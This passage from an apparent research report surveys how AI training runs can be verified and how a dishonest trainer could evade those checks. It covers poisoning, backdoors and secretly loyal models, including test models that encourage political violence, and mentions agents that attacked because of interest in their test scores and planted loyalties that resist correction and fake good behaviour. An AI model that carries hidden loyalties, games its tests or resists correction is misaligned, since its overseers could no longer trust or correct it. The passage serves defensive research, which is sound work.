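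A second attack exploited how the verifier chose which steps to check. With Q set to 5, the forger made five large, genuine updates in each pass through the data and invented the rest, so the verifier always picked the genuine ones.

Nguyen and colleagues built a check that avoids both mistakes. The trainer first publishes the whole procedure, including the learning rate, and commits to the saved weights with a Merkle root after each pass through the data. A random draw selects the segments to replay only after the trainer has committed. The verifier measures the error relative to how far the segment moved the weights, so smaller movements get a smaller tolerance. If a tenth of the segments are invented, replaying 44 random segments gives a 99% chance of catching at least one.

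Nguyen and colleagues also tried to check whether training runs were genuine from their gradient statistics, without replaying any training. Fabricated runs that copied the statistics of genuine ones looked just as normal. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier does a reference run. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters.

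A tolerance leaves some room for cheating however carefully the verifier sets it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that proof-of-learning shows only that the next saved weights are plausible, not that they are exactly right. Fang and colleagues also could not rule out that someone who knows the final weights can find a valid path to them with little computation. They traced the question to unsolved problems in optimisation theory. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust proof-of-learning as an open problem.

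### The trace that a recent example leaves

A model does better on examples it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this effect to check a trainer's claims. If the trainer used certain examples just before saving a set of weights, the model's error on them should be unusually low at that point. The paper also describes how the trainer can commit to the random seed in advance, and reports that its checks caught all attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

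This method provides good evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but little evidence about whether they also used undeclared data. Extra documents leave traces, but the verifier doesn't know which documents to test for. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the method could not reliably detect added data, which someone planting a backdoor would want to hide.

### Two trainers and a referee

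*Verde* (2025) replaces the tolerance with exact comparison. It applies refereed delegation, described earlier as a way to settle a dispute between two providers, to training. Two trainers run the same program on the same data, and each commits to its weights along the way. If their final weights match, the referee accepts them. If not, a binary search finds a step where the trainers agree on the weights going in but disagree on the weights coming out. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A similar search within that step finds a single operation, which the referee can run itself.

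Verde works only if honest trainers get bit-for-bit identical results, so it includes a library, RepOps, that makes the arithmetic reproducible across machines. Because results must match exactly, a dishonest trainer can't pass off small deviations as normal numerical differences.

This method requires a second complete training run and at least one honest trainer. *Verde* warns that trainers who rent from the same data centre could fail together. Someone has to pay both trainers, including for the time they spend on disputes. The method could suit a company that outsources a small job, but a developer spending $100 million on a model is unlikely to pay twice or to hand its data and training program to another company.

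### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof needs no second trainer and keeps the data and weights secret, but proving a training step takes much more computation than proving an answer because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight update. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews existing proofs of training, the largest of which involves a model with 13 billion parameters. A system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small correction to frozen weights, on that model. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run would take about three days of GPU time, and proving a million steps would take about eight years.

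Proofs that cover changes to all the weights have reached only tens of millions of parameters. Liu and Sharma cite a proving time of less than a second per update for one such system, zkDL, at 10 million parameters.

Like the proofs of inference described earlier, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which gives different results from ordinary GPU arithmetic. The differences matter more in training because they carry over from each step to the next. A proof of a whole-number run therefore can't verify weights produced by an ordinary run, so the developer would have to train the model in whole-number arithmetic.

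### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's own system, released in September 2026, gives up full proofs and adds far less work. A witness program runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machines and writes a record:

1. At the start, it records hashes of the starting weights and the training program, along with a random number that identifies the run.
2. Before each step, it records a compact sketch of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimiser's state (the running averages that training software keeps from earlier steps), and hashes of the batch. After the step, it records the new weights and state in the same way.
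3. It hashes these entries with a secret key to get a random number, which selects about 1% of steps for replay. For those, it runs the declared program again from the same starting point and compares the results.
4. It signs the entry, links it to the previous one with a hash, and replaces its signing key, so that nobody can go back and sign a different version.

The verifier checks the signatures and confirms that each step begins where the last one ended, that the right steps have replays, and that the final weights match the record. It doesn't repeat any training and needs only one processor core.

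The sketch makes it affordable to record the weights at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow random matrix Q and hashes the result:

r = θQ

If Q has l columns, any change to a row of θ that leaves the sketch r the same must alter at least l + 1 numbers in that row. Someone who changes only a few weights between steps will therefore alter the sketch and break the chain.

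Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests where the trainer secretly added, removed or swapped training sequences, the detection rate closely matched the rate predicted from 1% replay.

The record also contains a hash of every fixed-length sequence of consecutive tokens. A verifier can look up a benchmark question to check whether the model trained on it. The lookup finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded question.

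The system's security depends on the witness program, because the trainer's own computer does the replays and signs the results. Liu and Sharma hide the signing keys inside obfuscated software and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. This assumption is the weakest part of the system. Liu and Sharma cite a design by Stanley Chow and colleagues for hiding keys in software, but Olivier Billet and colleagues showed in 2004 how to extract the key from it. The software also shares a Python session with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there "best-effort". A cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscation but would be slower. Trusted hardware is another option, but a trainer that owns the machines could attack it physically.

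The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than a 1% replay rate would imply. A replay will catch a trainer who feeds in undeclared data, because this changes the optimiser's state, which the replay compares in full. But a trainer might leave that state alone and edit only the weights, in a way the sketch misses. The replay then compares just one randomly chosen weight. If Q has 20 columns, the trainer could evade the sketch by changing 21 weights in one row. In a model with 2 billion weights, the chance that a replay checks one of those 21 is about 1 in 100 million.

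Nobody has shown that such an edit would be useful. Liu and Sharma tried to construct one for a model with 100 million parameters, but floating-point rounding made every attempt detectable. However, small edits can matter, since flipping 84 bits put a backdoor in the image classifier described earlier.

The guarantee does not cover two other attacks. The first is a backdoor in the starting weights. Jia and colleagues handle this better by requiring an inherited model to have its own proof. Even starting weights that look random can hide one of the undetectable backdoors described earlier. Fixing the random seed in advance is safer than testing the weights statistically, because the verifier can regenerate the weights from the seed.

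The second is a malicious training program. The witness program confirms that the trainer ran the program it declared, but the verifier doesn't have to see that program. If the declared code creates backdoor examples in memory, as in the attack on loss code described earlier, every replay will create the same examples and produce matching results. Liu and Sharma limit the program's size so that it can't contain a whole hidden dataset, but a few lines are enough for this attack. Someone the verifier trusts would have to read the code to catch it.

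### Replay by outsiders

In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee does the replays instead of the trainer's machine. The system is for a company that pays a provider to fine-tune an open model. The company publishes the data and the procedure. The provider trains the model, saves the weights at the end of each long interval, and commits to them on a blockchain. The committee then replays some of the intervals, chosen at random.

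Committee members may have different GPUs, which can give slightly different results, so OVIG needs a tolerance. It compares gradients instead of weights because the update rule can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also checks the whole spread of differences, since a single total could hide a large error in a few places. Su and colleagues set the limits from honest runs on ten GPUs. With fixed settings, fewer than 0.5% of honest checks failed.

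OVIG detected every attack tested, including skipped batches, lower precision, altered data, and an attack that steered the gradient towards a chosen behaviour while staying within the limits. The steering attack got past proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting each. With intervals of 2,000 steps, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation for a Qwen3 model, not counting the runs that set the limits.

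Unlike the witness program, OVIG does not require trust in software on the suspect's computer. It does require most of the committee to be honest, and its members must be able to see the training data in a dispute. OVIG covers only cheating that shows up in the gradients, not attacks on the optimiser's state.

The provider forfeits a deposit if it fails an audit. If cheating saves $10,000 and an audit catches it 10% of the time, the provider must stand to lose more than $100,000 for cheating to be unprofitable on average. The deposit is a reasonable deterrent to a provider that wants to save money, but it is much less convincing against one that wants to plant a backdoor, because nobody else knows what the backdoor is worth to it.

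### What 1% of steps can catch

If a system replays each step with probability 1% and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching a trainer with f false steps is

1 − 0.99^f

| False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 459 | 99% |

Suppose a trainer secretly adds the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. If the documents were scattered at random through a large training run, nearly all would land in different steps, and the detection rate would be about 92%. But the trainer can pack 25 documents into each of ten steps, which cuts the rate to about 10%. Souly and colleagues found that packing makes poisoning less efficient, so the trainer would probably need more documents, though perhaps not many more steps. Replay is therefore much better at catching a trainer who skips much of the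 work than one who needs only a few false steps.

A trainer who can retry in secret has better odds of passing verification. With 250 false steps, 8% of runs pass, so the trainer would need about 12 complete runs on average to get one that passes. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to register each attempt and count an abandoned run as a failure.

If the same 250 documents are in the declared dataset, every replay passes, even one that repeats all the steps, because the declared program trained on exactly the declared data.

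Checking the data alone has the opposite problem. An auditor could read every document in the declared dataset and still miss the 250 that the trainer added from another file. The audit is informative only with evidence that the model was trained on exactly the data the auditor read, which proofs of training are meant to provide. They can also help if someone identifies a poisoned document later, because a trustworthy training record will show which models were trained on it and at which step, provided the text matches exactly.

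### Checking an agreement between states or companies

Governments have rules that depend on how a developer trained a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on developers to report the number. A treaty that limited training would need stronger evidence than self-reporting, because each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

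Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights, a private description of the program, and limits such as a maximum number of operations.
2. During training, its GPUs publish Merkle roots of their intermediate results, and a device belonging to the inspector hashes the traffic between machines. The second record makes it harder to invent a run that never took place.
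3. The inspector picks a step. The developer repeats it and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen results are correct, in the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually used.
4. Each proof adds to a running count of operations and fails if the count exceeds the limit.

If 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing them all. The same check would miss a single wrong entry among a million more than 99% of the time. The method is therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on computing than to finding a carefully placed backdoor.

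The researchers expect the system to add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly to make the arithmetic reproducible. Nobody has built the complete system, but they think a prototype is possible in about three years. They list 13 open problems and consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for even a million parameters, which seems to conflict with the VeriLoRA result they cite unless they mean a proof in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

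The design covers only pretraining at a single site, and only for dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. It doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, although many leading models use at least one of these. The inspector's device can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same machine. The researchers have no settled way to tell silent data corruption from cheating, so inspectors could mistake a faulty chip for a treaty violation.

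The other methods are even less suited to an agreement between rivals. A witness program would run on the suspect's computers. Refereed delegation would require a state to give its data and program to a second trainer that the other side trusts, and OVIG would require showing the data to a committee.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run the developer declared. A state could prove every step of a permitted model's training in one building while training a forbidden model in another. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the state's advanced chips, including where they are and what they are being used for.

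## Should integrity come first in AI security research?

Research money and skilled people are scarce, so funders and developers have to decide which security problems to work on first. Several writers think integrity should be at or near the top. Their case has five premises:

1. Integrity failures in AI can do great harm.
2. They are hard to notice and hard to undo.
3. They get less attention than stolen weights or outages.
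4. Research can make them rarer or less damaging.
5. Companies won't pay for enough of that research themselves.

Banerjee and Aarne argue for all five. Schneier argues mainly for the first and calls for research on the fourth. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026) makes a similar case about secret loyalties in particular, as does *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML.

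### How much harm

Schneier writes that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks, and that integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building one. This follows almost directly from his definition, which covers any manipulation of the training data, the model, its inputs, its outputs or the feedback it learns from. Prompt injection alone makes the claim plausible today.

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity more narrowly, so they base their argument on scale. A compromised coding agent can compromise everything it writes, while an ordinary software backdoor affects one program. In their scenario, set in 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal credentials from engineers at an AI company, work out what its data filters let through, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass. The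 company's next coding agent learns to add subtle bugs, but only when it sees signs that it is working on American software. The company finds out nine months later, and by then nobody can tell which of the programs updated in the meantime are safe.

As far as anyone knows, nothing like this has happened, and the public cases of poisoning described earlier are mostly minor or unproven. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, which plants a backdoor in an agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Microsoft had seen no attacker use it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, said the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

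Attackers also have easier options. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect criminals to bother with poisoning, because ransomware and data theft pay better. A criminal could buy shares and then have a poisoned model recommend them, but couldn't predict whether traders would follow the advice. Spies can keep using stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs.

A successful backdoor would stay hidden, so the lack of known cases proves little, but this doesn't suggest that attacks are common. A better reason to expect them is that the reward for an attack grows as governments and companies give more work to the same few models. The first premise is therefore well supported for prompt injection, but it is mostly a prediction for poisoned weights.

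### Secret loyalties

The worst forecasts involve secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues say that a model has one when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. They call this actor the principal, who could be a state, a company or an executive. In a summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they classify loyalties by how broad the conditions for acting are and how freely the model chooses what to do:

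| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker fixes the trigger** | A password makes the model insert one particular flaw into code. This is an ordinary backdoor. | A password makes the model help its principal in whatever way it thinks best. |
| **The model judges when to act** | The model inserts the flaw whenever it thinks this would help its principal. | The model looks for opportunities in every task and decides how to use them. |

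The bottom-right case differs most from an ordinary backdoor. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, the attacker gives the model a goal instead of a response to memorise. To pursue that goal, the model has to identify its principal and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge the risk of getting caught. Trigger inversion may find nothing because there is no fixed trigger.

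On the other hand, the number of plausible principals is limited. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) counts about 25 high-priority people or organisations, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors could never try every possible password, but they can test for loyalty to each plausible principal.

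In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, when a user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of matching conversations. The rate was at most 2.5% in similar conversations that lacked the activating condition, and at most 1% in those about a different politician.

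The researchers then audited the models without looking at the weights. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10–17% of answers.

Lamerton and Roger consider this detection rate low, but an auditor can ask many times. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 answers will expose it with probability

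1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Checking 25 principals this way would take only 750 answers. The method looks much weaker against models trained on the same kind of poison mixed with more clean data. When questioned directly, two of these models exposed the loyalty in about one answer in 30, and the one with the most clean data never did.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI judge that read samples of the data identified poisoned conversations, though less precisely as their share fell to 3.1%. That share is still nearly 20,000 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter backdoor experiment, so the result is little evidence of how well the check would work on pretraining data. But a loyalty may need more poison than a backdoor. Under matched conditions, a model learned a fixed-trigger backdoor from fewer than 1,000 examples, while each diluted loyalty model was trained on poisoned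 examples about 48,000 times.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. If so, the case falls outside the paper's definition, which requires intent, but it shows how a model can favour someone without being instructed to.

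### Why start before the danger exists

Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, situational awareness and independence to scheme for a principal. Forethought expects poisoning to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then tamper with its successors' training to pass on its loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a chief executive who orders an AI workforce to do this until loyal military systems can stage a coup.

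Forethought gives three reasons to begin now. The most important is that defenders need time to test and improve techniques. Research can also help predict when attacks will become feasible, and show which security measures a company should start building. For example, if defenders can win only with a record of all the training data, a company needs to set up that recording well before an attack.

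The forecasting argument already has some support. In January 2026, Forethought judged that behavioural tests could probably catch a secret loyalty. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed to catch a narrow one unless they knew which principal the model was loyal to.

*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* raises the natural objection that researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. Secret loyalties add a human attacker, who has to get access and choose a principal, and who will leave evidence. This gives defenders more to look for, but the attacker can also study the defenders' methods.

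### Poisoned weights and stolen weights

Simpler backdoors can also be hard to remove. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, which uses the length of the input as its trigger. Attackers can plant it with as few as 90 examples, and it still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Raghavan and Schneier write that fine-tuning preserves backdoors, but fine-tuning nearly removed some of the backdoors described earlier.

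Theft may be even harder to undo. A developer who discovers a backdoor can withdraw the model and retrain it, at great expense, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. This is a good reason not to rank integrity automatically above confidentiality.

However, retraining removes a backdoor only if the developer knows which data to leave out. Otherwise the new model may learn it again. A poisoned model with public weights is as hard to recall as a stolen one, and bugs a compromised agent wrote remain in other people's programs.

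Theft can also help an attacker poison a model. Forethought suggests that someone could copy the weights midway through training and make the copy secretly loyal. The attacker would then search for innocent-looking data that pushes the original model toward the same loyalty. Access controls protect against both theft and poisoning, and Banerjee and Aarne want a single set of standards to cover them.

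Ordinary tests can miss Lazarus's edits. AI agents could spot them when asked to look, but Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos says reliable detection requires the original weights. Kirkwood adds that Microsoft published no detection or false-alarm rates for these agents, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show the agents would catch edits designed to evade them.

### Is integrity neglected?

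Banerjee and Aarne compare integrity with the other two parts of the security triad, availability and confidentiality. Companies have good reason to prevent outages, which immediately cost them revenue. For the theft of model weights, the think tank RAND has described the threats and set out levels of protection, but no equivalent framework exists for integrity.

Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about one dollar to AI safety and security research for every 400 that go into advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of this philanthropic money goes to work at the intersection of AI and cybersecurity. The estimate doesn't separate integrity from confidentiality, so it supports spending more on AI security in general but doesn't show whether integrity should come first.

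There is also a lot of research on integrity. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has run a programme called TrojAI on detecting backdoors. An organisation is now dedicated to secret loyalties, according to *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, and MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a research training stream on them.

The premises about harm and neglect are hard to defend together because each is most plausible under a different definition of integrity. If integrity includes prompt injection and stickers on road signs, the harm is clear, but the term then covers much of the existing research on attacks against AI. If it includes only secret or unauthorised changes to a model, neglect is more plausible but the harm is more speculative. The claim of neglect is strongest for engineering inside AI companies, such as signed checkpoints and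 complete records of training data, which need staff and storage more than new research.

### What the experts thought research could achieve

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked specialists to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about each of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The first, which measured importance, was that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, which measured tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

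| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow (top of the ranking) | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.0 |

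These scores count against putting integrity first, at least for a funder with $10 million. They don't favour confidentiality much either, because protecting weights from theft scored about the same as protecting the supply chain. A tractability score of 3 means "neutral", so the experts were undecided about whether the money would help. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for supply-chain integrity and confidential computing.

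The survey is also weak evidence for any precise ranking. Of 515 people invited, 53 took part, and only four to seven rated each of the security areas in the table. The perfect importance score at the top came from three people. The survey closed in March 2025, before the 250-document result and the large fall in the cost of cryptographic proofs.

Later work gives some reason for optimism. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven models in its main test. The researchers had screened 13 models beforehand and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of their responses to trigger prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. A model that showed a hidden loyalty only once in a thousand opportunities would have failed that screening, so the test doesn't show whether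 the method works on the hardest cases.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Raghavan and Schneier are much less optimistic about today's AI agents. They describe a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast, smart agent can't verify its inputs. A smart, secure agent has to check everything slowly, and a fast, secure agent has deliberately limited abilities. They question whether the design of current models allows integrity at all. If it doesn't, the fourth premise fails for these models, and researchers should look for a different design.

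The trilemma is more convincing as a description of a trade-off than as a strict limit. A bank's agent could answer routine questions at full speed and use a slow, independent check only for transfers. It would be much safer than an agent with no checks, though less secure than one that checks everything.

Engineers have built reliable systems from unreliable parts for decades, which contradicts Raghavan and Schneier's further claim that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". Error-correcting memory repairs flipped bits, and Raghavan and Schneier themselves credit replication with keeping systems available despite failures. One reader of their essay commented that people can rely on hospitals even though hospitals are made up of fallible humans.

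The arithmetic is simple. Suppose three machines each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of one another, and a user accepts the majority answer. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the error rate of one machine.

This works only if the failures are independent. Three copies of one poisoned model would all respond to the same trigger. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. Banerjee argues that this works well against secret loyalties, since one attacker is unlikely to infiltrate every company. It helps less against poison planted on the open web, because several companies may train on the same pages. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable models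 to check its work.

### What companies will pay for

Banerjee and Aarne concede that an integrity failure would damage a company's reputation, but don't think this is enough to make companies solve such hard problems while racing to release new models.

Companies pay for integrity when they lose money without it. ByteDance looks for faulty chips because they spoil expensive training runs, and Anthropic helped develop a system for proving which model produced an answer. The fifth premise is therefore too broad if it covers all of computational integrity.

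The argument is stronger for secret loyalties. Customers can't see whether a model has one, so they can't reward a company for preventing it, and an executive who wants to plant one has no reason to fund work on detecting them. Kwon and colleagues think that market pressure, governance and public scrutiny may deal with open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favour someone, but they conclude that secret ones require technical solutions. Yet they also recommend governance in the form of strict controls on who can change the training process, and these controls would apply to executives too.

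### When a faithful training run produces a bad model

Even perfect integrity wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. A developer can train a model exactly as declared, on data nobody has tampered with, and still get a model with harmful aims. Banerjee cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, with no discussion of values. Some of the models then said that AI should enslave humans. Investigators traced the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents mainly to the agents' interest in how their tests were scored, not to poisoned training data.

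Someone who thinks accidental misalignment is the larger danger could accept all five premises and still put alignment first. Integrity would remain necessary, because a safety test is useful only if the tested model is the one people use.

Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment:

- Defenders can try the attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a possibility, not a likelihood.
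- The attacker will probably use an AI researcher to do the work, and has to give it instructions that a log can record.
- A loyalty in one company's model probably won't appear in another's.
- Catching an attacker makes it harder for that person to try again.
- The list of plausible principals is short.

These are real advantages, but Banerjee's claim that the defence is "strictly easier" goes too far. He also argues that a planted loyalty has to survive later training, so the attacker must teach the model to resist correction and fake good behaviour. Defenders would then face the concealment problem that makes accidental misalignment hard, and also an attacker who can test the model against their audits in advance.

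The argument is a good reason to start early on work with a long lead time, especially records of training data. A developer who never recorded a model's training data may be unable to reconstruct it after someone finds a backdoor. But the argument doesn't establish that integrity matters more than confidentiality or alignment.

### The agendas compared

Schneier's agenda is the broadest. He wants to revive the rare word "integrous", meaning having integrity, and calls for research into integrous system design, including how to measure integrity, how to build sensors and processors whose outputs people can verify, and how to recover from a breach. He points out that computers already have simple recovery tools, such as the undo button and the reboot, which returns a machine to a known good state. The nearest equivalent for a model is restoring an earlier checkpoint, which works only if the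 developer knows the checkpoint is clean.

Banerjee and Aarne are more specific. Their four approaches are to secure the infrastructure, audit the data, audit the model, and monitor and restrict the model at run time in case an attack has got past everything else. They propose four actions for the US government:

1. Organise exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies, and specialist firms try to poison models on separate test systems. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team exposed serious weaknesses in military networks using publicly available tools.
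2. Write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest should withstand about ten skilled attackers with $1 million, and the highest should withstand a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.
3. Set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that do so.
4. Hire three programme managers at advanced research agencies such as DARPA to run research on AI integrity.

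Forethought concentrates on contests between a red team that poisons a model and a blue team that tries to catch it. It divides the research according to how well AI companies protect themselves:

| | Prevents model swaps | Audits the finished model | Records all training data | Suggested share of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No | 55% |
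| **Plan C** | No | Yes | No | 5% |

The note suggests that leading companies were at Plan C in January 2026, when swapping in a loyal model was probably easier than poisoning one. Plan C gets little research effort because preventing swaps is an ordinary security problem. Plan B gets the most because companies may have no better protection if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. One proposed experiment would train ten known passwords into a model, then train them out to see whether an unknown eleventh also disappears.

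Kwon and colleagues also want researchers to build test models with loyalties and try existing defences on them. They ask how secure the defenders' own tools are, since an attacker could plant a backdoor in the model that checks other models. They cite a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

The National Academies took a different approach at a two-day meeting in April 2026, held at the request of the US National Science Foundation. The programme in National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) has sessions on defining AI security, modelling threats, adapting older security methods, securing agents and evaluating defences, but none on integrity as such. The meeting was meant to identify priorities, and nothing in the programme suggests that the organisers had already put integrity first. Public funding for it was modest.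 NSF's *EAGER* describes a $250,000 award for a workshop and a paper.

The agendas have much in common. Banerjee and Aarne, Forethought, and Kwon and colleagues all want people to attack models deliberately and measure which defences work. That would also help answer Schneier's question about measuring integrity. The Academies also devoted a session to evaluation.

Researchers disagree about some of the facts. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, while *AI-Enabled Coups* says leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk. Researchers also disagree about how soon models could sustain a loyalty, whether audits will keep up, and whether language models can ever reliably separate instructions from data. Experiments could settle many of these questions, but it is hard to test how likely an executive is to plant a loyalty.

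Other disagreements are about values. Schneier's agenda covers failures caused by honest mistakes, while Forethought is concerned with attacks that could let someone seize power. Two people could agree on the probability of every kind of failure and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing an unlikely catastrophe rather than frequent, limited harm.

They could also disagree about whom to trust. Banerjee and Aarne would have intelligence agencies test AI companies and classify the results, yet Banerjee's list of possible principals includes senior American officials. Publishing research raises a similar problem, because the method for making a test model with a secret loyalty can also be used in an attack. In a discussion below *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, one of its authors suggests publishing what researchers learn from such models but not how they made them. That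 would give attackers less help but make the results harder for other defenders to check.
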